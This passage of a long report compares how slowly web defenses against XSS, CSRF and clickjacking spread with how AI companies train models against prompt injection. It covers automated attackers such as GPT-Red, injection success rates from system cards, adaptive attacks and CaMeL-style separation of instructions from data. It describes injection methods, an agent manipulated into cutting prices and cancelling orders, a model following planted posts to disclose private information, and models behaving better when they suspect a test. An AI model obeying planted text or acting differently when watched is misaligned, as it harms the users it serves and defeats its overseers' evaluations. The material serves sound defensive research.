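| 2012 | Top 20,000 | 972 (4.86%) | Lekies and colleagues |
| Late 2013 | Top 1 million | About 30,000 (3%) | Mozilla |

The samples differ too much to show a precise trend, but adoption was clearly still low more than three years after the last major browser added support. In the most thorough survey, from 2012, Lekies and colleagues examined 1.9 million pages on 20,000 sites, including pages one link away from each front page. They found some protection on 2,975 sites, or 14.88 percent. Frame busting, used by 11.15 percent of sites, was still more than twice as common as the header, and only two sites used CSP for this purpose.

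These figures somewhat overstate the neglect. Lekies and colleagues detected frame busting by checking whether a framed page redirected the window, so they would have missed scripts that only hid the page. Some sites also had nothing worth protecting. Only 265 of the 972 sites that sent the header did so on their front page, but that was consistent with Microsoft's advice. In *Combating ClickJacking With X-Frame-Options* (2010), Lawrence recommended the header for pages such as checkouts and bank transfers, because using it everywhere would also block harmless framing.

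### What stays unprotected

Some pages have to work inside other sites' frames. A "Like" button is one example, and the company that offers it can't list every blog that might embed it. Ross and Gondrom give the example of a shop that lets partners display its "buy" button. The shop can't block framing of the button itself, so the button should open a confirmation page that can't be framed, which brings back the extra click that one-click shopping was supposed to remove.

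Changes to cookies have since protected many sites that never sent the header. Browsers withhold `Lax` and `Strict` cookies from a page framed by another site, so the shop would treat the customer as logged out. Firefox's Total Cookie Protection has a similar effect. Neither protects an embedded service that needs to recognize its users.

Clickjacking also works without frames. In one version that Lekies and colleagues describe, the attacker's page opens the shop in a second window, hidden behind the first, and asks the visitor to double-click. The first click brings the hidden window to the front, and the second lands on the "buy" button. The visitor is logged in to the shop as usual, and X-Frame-Options and `frame-ancestors` don't apply because the shop's page is not in a frame.

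## How long the web's fixes took and why

A usable protection against each of the three web attacks came out within nine years of the attack being named, and the one for clickjacking came out within six months. Getting protection onto most websites took much longer, and for XSS it still hasn't happened.

### The lags side by side

The table gives lags in years from the attack's naming, with the lag from first notice in parentheses.

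| Attack | First platform defense | Support in all major browsers | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS (noticed December 1999, named January 2000) | 8.7 (8.8): Django escapes text by default, September 2008 | 16.7 (16.8): at least part of CSP, September 2016 | Not reached by June 2026, after 26.4 (26.5) |
| CSRF (noticed 1997, named June 2001) | 6.5 (about 11): Rails adds tokens by default, December 2007 | 21.8 (about 26): Fetch Metadata headers, March 2023 | 16.4 (about 21): OWASP reports the flaw in 5 percent of applications, November 2017 |
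| Clickjacking (noticed June 2002, named September 2008) | 0.5 (6.8): X-Frame-Options in Internet Explorer 8, March 2009 | 2.0 (8.3): X-Frame-Options, September 2010 | Not reached through the header by June 2026, after 17.8 (24.0); about 14 (20) if changes to cookies count |

The attacks passed the milestones in different orders. Frameworks had made CSRF uncommon years before every browser could reliably report where a request came from. Every browser had protection against clickjacking within two years, but most sites still don't send the header that turns it on. Anyone who bases a forecast on the web's lag has to say which milestone they mean.

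Several of the dates are disputed. Attackers were storing scripts on other people's pages in the 1990s, so the first notice of XSS could be dated earlier. The browser date for XSS counts partial support for CSP. Trusted Types, which addresses DOM-based XSS, a form CSP handles badly, reached the last major browser only in February 2026, 26.1 years after XSS was named.

The 1997 cookie standard treated the danger of CSRF mainly as a privacy problem. Counting from the Zope engineers' clearer description in May 2000 would shorten the lags from first notice by about three years. Treating the `SameSite` label as the browser defense would make the date of that defense earlier, since Firefox supported the label from 2018. The date for wide deployment is less well supported because it comes from security companies' clients, and most of the frameworks that Likaj and colleagues later reviewed still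 left the protection to developers.

The first notice of clickjacking could be dated to Ruderman's report in 2002 or to Hansen and Grossman's work in early 2007. The date when protection was widely deployed depends on what counts as protection. In *With Carrots & Sticks*, Braun (2025) points to Chrome's cookie default, Safari's tracking prevention and Firefox's Total Cookie Protection, which Mozilla rolled out in 2022. From these he concludes that browsers should no longer send most cookies with cross-site requests. Withholding those cookies is enough to stop the usual clickjacking attack but is less reliable against CSRF.

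### What websites send in 2026

Security researcher Scott Helme (2026) has periodically crawled the million most popular sites for over a decade. On June 13, 2026, 819,002 of them responded. The table compares the two opt-in headers with encryption, which the web adopted much faster.

| Protection | August 2015 | June 2022 | June 2026 | Share in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | 1,365 | 79,549 | 170,057 | 21% |
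| X-Frame-Options | 55,042 | 201,170 | 327,918 | 40% |
| Redirect to an encrypted page | 62,043 | 589,979 | 658,038 | 80% |

Of the 314,878 sites that set a cookie, 176,300, or 56 percent, used the `SameSite` label.

Many of the CSP policies do little against XSS. Helme found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8 percent of them, and only 0.2 percent, on 318 sites, required Trusted Types. But Report URI's *Google chose CSP* points out that browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when the policy also has a nonce, and developers often leave it in for old browsers. A nonce appeared in 24.7 percent of the policies, so if all of those also contained `unsafe-inline`, the setting would be active in only about 22 percent. A policy without `unsafe-inline` may still not protect against XSS, because it may have no rules about scripts and control only framing or encryption.

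The Web Almanac, an annual survey by the HTTP Archive, found CSP on 21.9 percent of sites in 2025, up from 18.5 percent a year earlier, according to Report URI. Braun cites the Almanac as finding that fewer than 20 percent of sites have a policy that controls scripts, and that 90 percent of policies allow inline scripts. The 90 percent is much higher than Helme's figure, perhaps because the two surveys count different sets of policies. Helme runs Report URI, which sells CSP monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But his raw data are public, and the Almanac's adoption figure is within about a point of his.

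Helme's crawler requests only each site's homepage, which can make a site look less protected than it is. Many of his company's customers send a policy only with account and payment pages. Google's homepage only reports violations of its strict policy, while Gmail, Google Docs and the Google Account pages enforce theirs. The crawler also misses the CSRF tokens that frameworks put in forms after a user logs in.

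Headers can also make a site look safer than it is. The `SameSite` count doesn't separate `Strict` and `Lax` from `None`, which gives no protection. 163,114 sites, nearly as many as send CSP, still send a header that controls XSS filters browsers have abandoned.

A defense can protect much of what people do online even if very few websites use it. The 318 sites that require Trusted Types are about 0.04 percent of those that responded, but according to Report URI, Trusted Types are present or enforced on roughly one in ten pages that people load in Chrome. This is presumably because a few of the sites that use them are very large.

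### Why some defenses spread and others stalled

Defaults explain much of the difference. CSRF is the only one of the three attacks against which sites arguably deployed their own protections widely, and popular frameworks had turned those protections on by default. The developers of most sites never added the opt-in defenses.

Encryption is the main exception. It was also opt-in, but Braun puts its adoption at over 90 percent after ten years. Site owners had incentives to adopt it. Browser makers reserved new features for encrypted pages, Google ranked encrypted sites higher in search results, and from 2016 Let's Encrypt provided the necessary certificates for free. A site owner who adds CSP gets no new features or better ranking, and may spend months repairing scripts. Braun calls his list of milestones anecdotal, so it doesn't show how much each incentive for encryption mattered.

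Many of the defenses began as opt-in for fear of breaking sites. In *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* (2024), Lukas Weichselbaum, who leads Google's web security team, describes a new default as the ideal fix because it protects every existing and future site at once. He calls opting in "Plan B". He gives the example of `document.domain`, a setting that let a page loosen its own origin. Browser engineers could lock it by default only after measuring who used it and helping the affected sites. The attempt to make `Lax` the default for cookies in Firefox failed because too many sites depended on the old behavior.

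Braun describes the usual way around this. Browser makers offer a safer feature, discourage the old one, let sites opt in, wait, and then make the safer feature the default. The process "usually takes many years". He would apply it to XSS by having the browser sanitize any text that a page inserts through `innerHTML`, at first only for sites that opt in and later for all sites except those that opt out.

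Some companies released protections before others had agreed on them. Microsoft's early release of X-Frame-Options gave users clickjacking protection years before there was a standard. Google also moved early with Trusted Types, but the results came more slowly. Mike West's *Trusted Types for DOM Manipulation* (2017) proposed them based on a system Google already used internally. When Google prepared to ship them in October 2019, Anne van Kesteren, an editor of the HTML standard, asked how it could do so with many issues still open. He recalled no discussion of the "rather invasive changes" with the groups responsible for the affected standards.

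Google shipped Trusted Types in Chrome anyway in May 2020. Almost two years later, in *Request for Position*, Patrick was still asking the developers of Safari's engine for their opinion. His employer, the software consultancy Igalia, was willing to do the work, which he called "moderately large". Safari and Firefox followed more than five years after Chrome. By then, the specification had changed so much that Chrome did much worse on the shared tests than the other two, Wang told Mozilla's developers. Google planned to ship an updated version two weeks before Firefox's release.

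It's hard to say whether waiting would have been better. Chrome users got more than five years of extra protection on Google's sites, but the objections were reasonable, since the history of X-Frame-Options shows that other browsers may have to copy an early mistake. The difference in speed probably has more to do with the size of the changes. X-Frame-Options only required the browser to make one decision about a frame, while Trusted Types changed dozens of functions that pages use all the time.

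Standards bodies helped in some cases and hindered in others. The shared specification and tests for Trusted Types let engineers build matching versions for Safari and Firefox, and gave Google a reason to correct its own. CSP's designers left framing rules out of their first version, so the more flexible control against clickjacking arrived late. CSP also became a standard before anyone had made it practical for ordinary sites. Braun complains that it lacked compatibility with existing pages "from the get go", and its designers spent the next two versions adding nonces and `strict-dynamic` to make up for that.

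Large intermediaries can move much faster than browser makers or standards bodies. Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors to speed up and protect traffic, handles traffic for 361,366 of the sites in Helme's crawl, or 44 percent. It enabled Network Error Logging by default for its customers. This feature asks browsers to report failed connections. In 2020, about 12,000 sites had the header that tells browsers where to send these reports. By June 2026, 289,021 did, and about 97 percent of those directed the reports to Cloudflare.

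That is a best case, because asking for error reports can't break a page. A useful CSP differs for each site, and Cloudflare can't easily tell which of a customer's scripts are meant to be there. An intermediary could add X-Frame-Options more easily, but the header would break any page that its owner wants other sites to display.

Attacks often harmed people who couldn't fix the cause. The flaw at ING Direct put customers' savings at risk, but the browser makers whose cookie rules allowed it stood to lose nothing. This probably slowed the fixes, though its effect is hard to separate from that of people not knowing about CSRF.

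The best evidence that cost matters comes from companies that both made browsers and ran websites. In 2008, people reported XSS to Microsoft more often than any other type of flaw, and Braun writes that this led the company to build its XSS filter. Google had an even stronger reason to act because it made a browser, ran some of the largest sites on the web, wrote the frameworks those sites used, and paid outsiders for every serious flaw they found.

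### How Google nearly eliminated XSS

In *Modern Security Features for web applications*, Weichselbaum (2023) counted 1,376 Google applications for outside users, written in four main server languages with more than 16 template systems. Around 2020, Google was still learning of over 100 XSS flaws a year.

The strategy began with the view that security flaws are the fault of unsafe tools rather than the developers who use them. Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, compares such tools to an extension cord with a plug on each end. If someone connects it to the wall first, the exposed prongs at the other end are live, and a warning label won't help much. A developer on a typical application faces hundreds or thousands of places where a mistake could create a flaw, and nobody gets all of them right. Kern therefore wants the tools to make such mistakes impossible.

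Google could do this because most of its large services share one code repository and a small number of frameworks. Its engineers applied the rule behind Trusted Types to the code itself, so a program that passes ordinary text to a risky function doesn't compile. Google had started doing the same for database commands in 2013. According to Google's *An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* (2024), over the following decade nobody found an SQL injection flaw in the hundreds of applications covered.

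Strict CSP added a second barrier in the browser. In a 2019 case study, CSP blocked more than 60 percent of XSS flaws on sensitive domains, which Weichselbaum called "not perfect, but pretty good in practice". Weichselbaum reports that Google enforced policies with nonces on 62 percent of its outgoing traffic in 2019 and 85 percent in 2023. By July 2024 more than 900 applications, including internal ones, had such a policy.

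Google used Trusted Types against many of the flaws that remained. *Trusted Types - mid 2021 report* (Kotowicz, 2021) describes moving 130 services to them. Engineers first ran each service in a mode that only reported violations, so they could see what would break. Of the 88 causes of violations they identified, 53 were in Google's shared libraries, 20 in the applications and 15 in outside code. Fixing one library could remove violations from many services, and after the early trials Google moved more than 100 services in parallel. By July 2021, nobody had found DOM-based XSS in any of the 130, although engineers had exempted some risky old code where it was still possible.

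Kotowicz also checked confirmed DOM-based flaws from past reports and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61 percent of them. Many of the rest came from faulty programs for cleaning HTML. This more cautious estimate is probably a better guide to what another company should expect than the result of zero flaws in 130 services.

Old applications needed a separate effort. Google's security team had learned that developers asked to add CSP themselves tended to write policies an attacker could bypass, so security engineers made the changes across hundreds of applications, released them gradually and watched for breakage. In 2023, by Weichselbaum's count, they brought strict CSP to 166 more services and Trusted Types to 176, and removed 438 old uses of functions that could cause DOM-based XSS. About 600 applications enforced Trusted Types by July 2024.

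Google reports that hundreds of applications built on the hardened frameworks averaged less than one XSS flaw a year in total over three years. Google Photos, which used such frameworks from the start, never had one. In the company's core products, many of them much older, XSS fell by 90 percent over a decade, which is the more relevant figure for anyone with old code to protect. Google has an interest in making its program look good, but outside researchers could earn money by proving it wrong.

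Few other organizations could copy all of this, because they would need control over the whole code base and specialists to maintain the shared tools. Mozilla hopes the Sanitizer API and Trusted Types will let developers prevent XSS "without the need for a dedicated security team", but outside Google even skilled teams have found the work slow. Early tests on Facebook's main application found a long list of violations. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, was easier. A scan found 108 violations, and three quarters were trivial to fix.

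### Tracing the fall in bounty payments

People often describe Google's success through its bug bounties, the rewards it pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but the figures differ. Weichselbaum's slides put XSS at 35.6 percent of payouts in 2018, CSRF at 3.2 percent and clickjacking at 4.2 percent. *Trusted Types: DOM XSS Protections at Scale* (Ozmen, 2024), another set of slides from Google, repeats the 35.6 percent without a year. Report URI gives 30 percent for 2018 and 4.1 percent for 2023, and attributes both to Google without naming a document. The 35.6 percent is therefore the better figure for 2018, and the 4.1 percent deserves less confidence.

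The share also exaggerates how much XSS payouts fell. Google paid a total of $3.4 million in 2018, according to ITPro's *Google spent $10 million on bug bounty payouts last year* (2024), and $10 million in 2023, according to Google (2024). If the shares apply to those totals, XSS payouts fell by two thirds, from about $1.2 million to about $410,000, while the share fell by almost nine tenths. Rewards for other kinds of flaws had grown, and in 2023 they included $3.4 million for Android and Google devices. The dollar amounts for XSS are rough, because the slide for 2018 doesn't mention flaws in Chrome or the Android system, so its share may apply to a smaller total.

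Lower rewards for XSS probably don't explain the fall. Rewards in Google's main program hardly changed between 2013 and July 2024 (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, 2025). Google then raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010, which let the researchers study the effect of higher rewards.

The study examined 957 flaws that outsiders had reported in 2023 and 2024. Reports of real flaws rose by about 13 a month, from roughly 37 to 50. Overall, doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20 percent more flaws. The response to higher payments was much stronger for the most sensitive services, where the rate rose from one flaw every three months to more than three a month. Experienced researchers shifted to these services, and a few very productive newcomers joined, though the total number of newcomers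 hardly changed.

The finding about sensitive services is based on small numbers, about six flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. Google also launched a separate program for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted some of the extra reports. But two Google programs with unchanged reward rules had no significant increase, so the higher rewards probably had an effect.

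Higher rewards can help researchers find dangerous flaws sooner, but each report usually gets only one flaw fixed. Google paid for XSS reports for years, and researchers kept finding more flaws until its engineers changed the frameworks. Google's total bounty spending has kept rising since XSS declined, reaching a record of more than $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

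## How far training has made models resistant

An AI company can train its next model on a successful injection and on thousands of variations of it, so it can learn more from a reported flaw than a website's owner can. This training has made the best models much harder to hijack. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect injections succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and 0.21 percent against GPT-6 Astra a month later. Attackers who can keep trying still succeed much more often, and training has not produced a guarantee against any kind of injection.

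### Ranking messages by their source

Much of this training teaches a model the instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by where they come from. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with three ranks for the system message, the user's messages and the results of tool calls. OpenAI later added a rank for developers. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the order from highest to lowest is now system, developer, user and tool, and a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool results.

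*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule more exactly. The rule starts with every response the model could give and applies the messages in order of rank, highest first. Each message narrows the set to the responses it permits, unless that would leave none, in which case the model ignores the message. In set notation, if *B* is the set of responses still permitted and *C* is the set that the next message permits, the new set is *B* ∩ *C*, or *B* if the two don't overlap.

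Suppose the developer of the shopping agent caps spending at $50, and a planted review contains an instruction to buy a $90 kettle. The agent can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the review. But an instruction to buy a $45 kettle from the attacker's store conflicts with nothing, because the customer never named a brand. Taken literally, a rule to ignore only conflicting instructions would let the reviewer choose the kettle. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this by giving tool output no authority, but then the model has to distinguish instructions on the page from information about kettles.

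OpenAI lists three difficulties in training a model to follow the hierarchy. The model may fail a test because the instructions were complicated, even though it ranked them correctly. A second model, which grades the answers, can be wrong. The model being trained can also learn to refuse everything, which makes it safe but useless.

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, designed their training set around these problems:

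1. A language model writes a simple high-ranking order, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacking model without safety training writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the target break the order. It tries the message on the target, sees the result and revises, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. The target answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely.

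The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them against an improving target. Some tasks also penalize the target for refusing harmless requests. For example, if the system message includes a password and says it isn't confidential, the target loses the point for refusing to reveal it. When the researchers left these tasks out of training, the target refused far more harmless requests.

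Training GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, in this way raised its average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Most of these benchmarks set a user's message against a system or developer message, so they mainly measure resistance to direct injection. The results on indirect injection were uneven. The model went from resisting 44 percent of the attacks in a fixed set from OpenAI to resisting all of them, but on a public benchmark it improved only from 88 to 91 percent. It also became slightly worse as an assistant, with its answers beating those of an older OpenAI model 66 percent of the time, down from 71.

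The most demanding test used 127 paid people, who could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of task type and system they broke. They succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one. Adding a monitor to check the trained model's answers lowered the second figure to 7.1 percent. Guo and colleagues then stopped training the target model and trained an attacking model against it, and the attacker's success rate kept rising.

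### Training the attacker too

Guo and colleagues ended their paper by asking what would happen if the attacker and the target learned at the same time. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described such a system. Its attacker is a model trained only to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type.

GPT-Red controls one part of a simulated task, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. It earns a reward when its text makes a defending model fail. The defending models earn a reward for resisting and finishing the user's task, so they can't earn it by just stopping work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it.

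OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of a public injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 percent. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI does not say how much time each side spent, so the gap may partly reflect how many attacks a machine can try.

The defending models also improved. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had found a new class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had learned of the class and trained against it, they still succeeded up to 10 percent of the time.

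OpenAI reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. If so, the model was not resisting attacks just by doing less.

### What the system cards report

AI companies publish safety test results in documents called system cards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an August 3 update to the GPT-5.6 card. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77 percent of its indirect ones, about 75 times the rate. Two sister models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32 and 2.94 percent of the indirect attacks.

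Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist than direct ones. A chatbot loses nothing by refusing a hostile request, but an agent has to ignore the planted sentence and still use the rest of the page to do what the user asked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent between one leading model and the next, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. Other models in the family did not share all of this gain. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card, gives secondhand October figures that imply failure rates of 2.87 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20 percent for GPT-6 Luna. If the test was the same, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra.

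The companies use different attacks and count success differently, so the figures below can be compared only within a row.

| Test | What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | Share of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra 8.5% |
| Anthropic's test of an agent that operates a screen | First attempt, without extra safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% |
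| The same agent | At least one success in 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Anthropic's adaptive attacks on a coding agent | Success rate, with 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 2.09%, Claude Fable 5 0.41% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, took its attacks from contests held in early 2026. Its results deserve more weight than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI trained its models with GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red's attacks to test them. GPT-6 Astra was much more resistant to attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests, but the size of the improvement differed. On Gray Swan's measure, it was about threefold.

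The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that the model withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment. Opus 4.6 also ran the email assistant that nobody could trick in Fernando Irarrázaval's public contest. One model can therefore look almost unbreakable or badly exposed, depending on its task and who is attacking it. The figures for Fable 5 come from a summary of its system card by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm. Anthropic rated a related model, Mythos 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, though Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark.

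GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly in a setting that its injection tests did not cover. OpenAI gave it a browsing task with access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the posts in 52 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra followed none of them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behavior, so the 52 percent does not estimate how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. Still, a buyer who had seen only the 3.77 percent would not have expected a result this high.

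Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test would do better in tests than in real use.

### Attackers who adapt

A test of a defense is static if the attacks were written in advance and adaptive if the attacker adjusts them to the defense. A static test can show that a defense is bad, but a good result is little evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who can study it.

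Published defenses have often withstood static attacks but failed against adaptive ones. *PISmith* (2026) examines Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections. Static attacks rarely worked on it, but a trained attacking model usually broke it within ten attempts. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, *The attacker moves second*, whose title summarizes the reason. A developer has to finish a defense before releasing it, and an attacker can then take as long as necessary to find what the developer missed.

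Training on successful attacks, as OpenAI does, works only if the attacks are varied enough. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in November that a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker defense.

Researchers used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of injections, then tested both copies against three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set was fooled 47.5 percent of the time, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set 27.5 percent of the time.

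The agent trained on the larger collection of attacks was hijacked more often in three of the four setups, which covered two models and two training methods. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the test had only 40 tasks, so the largest difference was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three setups, including the one where the larger collection did better, the gap was one or two tasks. The researchers had also picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. And both agents were trained on attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is worse than none.

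The explanation from He and colleagues is still plausible. An attacking model earns its reward for any success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick everywhere. Both tools include a reward for variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had found that an attacking model could earn this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

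To check this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then measured how well the list explained attacks that neither tool had produced. For both tools, the score stopped rising early in training, even as the number of successful injections kept growing.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for successful injections that the list doesn't yet account for. Agents trained on the results almost completely resisted static attacks. Attackers that revised their injections up to about 250 times still succeeded on as many as 10 percent of the 40 tasks. The training did not make the agents overcautious, a serious problem with simpler methods. One of those methods cut the share of ordinary tasks that a Llama model completed from 40 to 15 percent.

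These models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were far smaller than the ones OpenAI sells. GPT-Red also trained against many defenders at once, which should encourage variety. OpenAI's falling failure rates suggest that it has avoided the worst of the problem. But the number of attacks a company has trained on is a poor measure of safety.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 percent per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

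| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Attempts for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% | 18 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% | 330 |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 1,386 |

By this arithmetic, an attacker needs 18 attempts for an even chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and 330 against GPT-6 Astra. That increase would discourage someone who writes each injection by hand, but it matters much less to someone with a program that writes them, since the search methods He and colleagues used already made about 250 attempts per task.

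Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. If attacks always succeed on one task out of 100 and never on the rest, the average success rate is 1 percent. Someone who attacks a randomly chosen task 100 times also has only a 1 percent chance of success, because repeating an attack on the same task doesn't change the result.

Opus 4.6 was partly like this. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 86 percent of the time within 10 attempts and 98 percent within 20. Anthropic measured 78.6 percent after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The results of human attacks on GPT-5 Mini, reported by Guo and colleagues, fit the same pattern. Attackers succeeded on 0.4 percent of attempts against the trained version and made about 52 attempts per task. If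 those attempts had been independent, they would have succeeded on roughly 19 percent of tasks, but they succeeded on 11.7 percent.

Other departures from independence favor the attacker. People and programs learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt is usually better than the first. Attackers can also practice where the defender can't see them fail. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of the agent, then used what it had learned on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, offer a newly ordered item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. David C of the NCSC advises operators to look for failed attempts in their logs, but an operator who did so would have missed the ones made in the simulation.

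Millions of people use copies of the same model, so an injection that works on one customer's shopping agent will often work on another's. An attacker who finds it after 330 attempts often won't need another 330 for the next customer. Injections can also spread by themselves. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers found injections that made agents in simulated environments copy the injections into emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents would read them.

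### A lower rate and a fixed rule

The browser defenses that lasted block every attack they cover, not just a percentage of them. If an online shop sends `X-Frame-Options: DENY`, the browser refuses to show the page in a frame, however many times an attacker tries. Attackers had to look for something the rule didn't cover.

Rules also leave some kinds of flaws uncovered, as strict CSP did at Google. But an attacker who found a covered flaw gained nothing by trying again, and engineers could study the uncovered flaws and write a rule for them, as Google did with Trusted Types. When a trained model resists 99.79 percent of injection attempts, the 0.21 percent that succeed don't belong to a known category of text that someone could ban.

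Unlike the web's opt-in rules, training protects everyone who uses the model. Browsers' XSS filters had this advantage too, and browser makers still abandoned them. But AI companies can improve their models much faster than browser makers improved those filters, and defenses outside the model can limit what a successful injection does.

A browser maker can keep the code that enforces `DENY` from one version to the next, but an AI company has to train resistance into each new model, and the new model can be less resistant than the last. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and compensated by making both models more cautious about high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a different attack from prompt injection, but companies use much the same kind of training to resist both.

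## Separating instructions from data outside the model

Ordinary software outside the model can enforce rules that training can't guarantee. Parameterized queries do this for databases, and Trusted Types does it for web pages. Researchers have since built similar boundaries for AI agents, and the strictest prevent text planted by an attacker from adding any action to an agent's plan, no matter how many times the attacker tries. But agents with these boundaries usually complete fewer tasks, and when the user wants an agent to base a choice on text that contains an attack, the attack can still sway that choice.

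### Planning before reading

In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. Only one can use tools, and text from outside goes only to the other. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and in 2025 published a stronger version called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) described it as the first mitigation he had seen whose creators claimed strong guarantees.

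Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent built on CaMeL for a well-reviewed kettle under $50:

1. A language model, the planner, receives the customer's request and a description of the available tools. It sees no web pages. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a page, the interpreter gives the page to another model, the reader, with a narrow question. The reader has no tools, and the planner never sees its answers.
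4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the call and its labels and then allows or denies it.

A simplified program might look like this:

```
best_rating = 0
for page in search_store("kettle"):
    price = ask_reader("Price in dollars?", page, number)
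    rating = ask_reader("Average review, 1 to 5?", page, number)
    if price < 50 and rating > best_rating:
        choice, best_rating = page, rating
order(choice, ship_to=saved_address)
```

A planted review that tells the agent to order from the attacker's store can't add that order, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the review. The reader may follow the review's instructions, but it can only return a number. An attacker who sells a kettle in the same store could still get the reader to report a perfect rating.

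The labels close the gap in Willison's original design. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can make the reader return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document to the wrong person even though its plan is correct. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the notes, so a policy can block the message or require the user's approval. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with checks on the program before it runs.

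*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a small programming language designed for agents. Changing data labeled untrusted can't change any value that the program accepts as trusted. Like a browser's refusal to show a page in a frame, this holds no matter how many times an attacker tries.

### What CaMeL costs and leaves out

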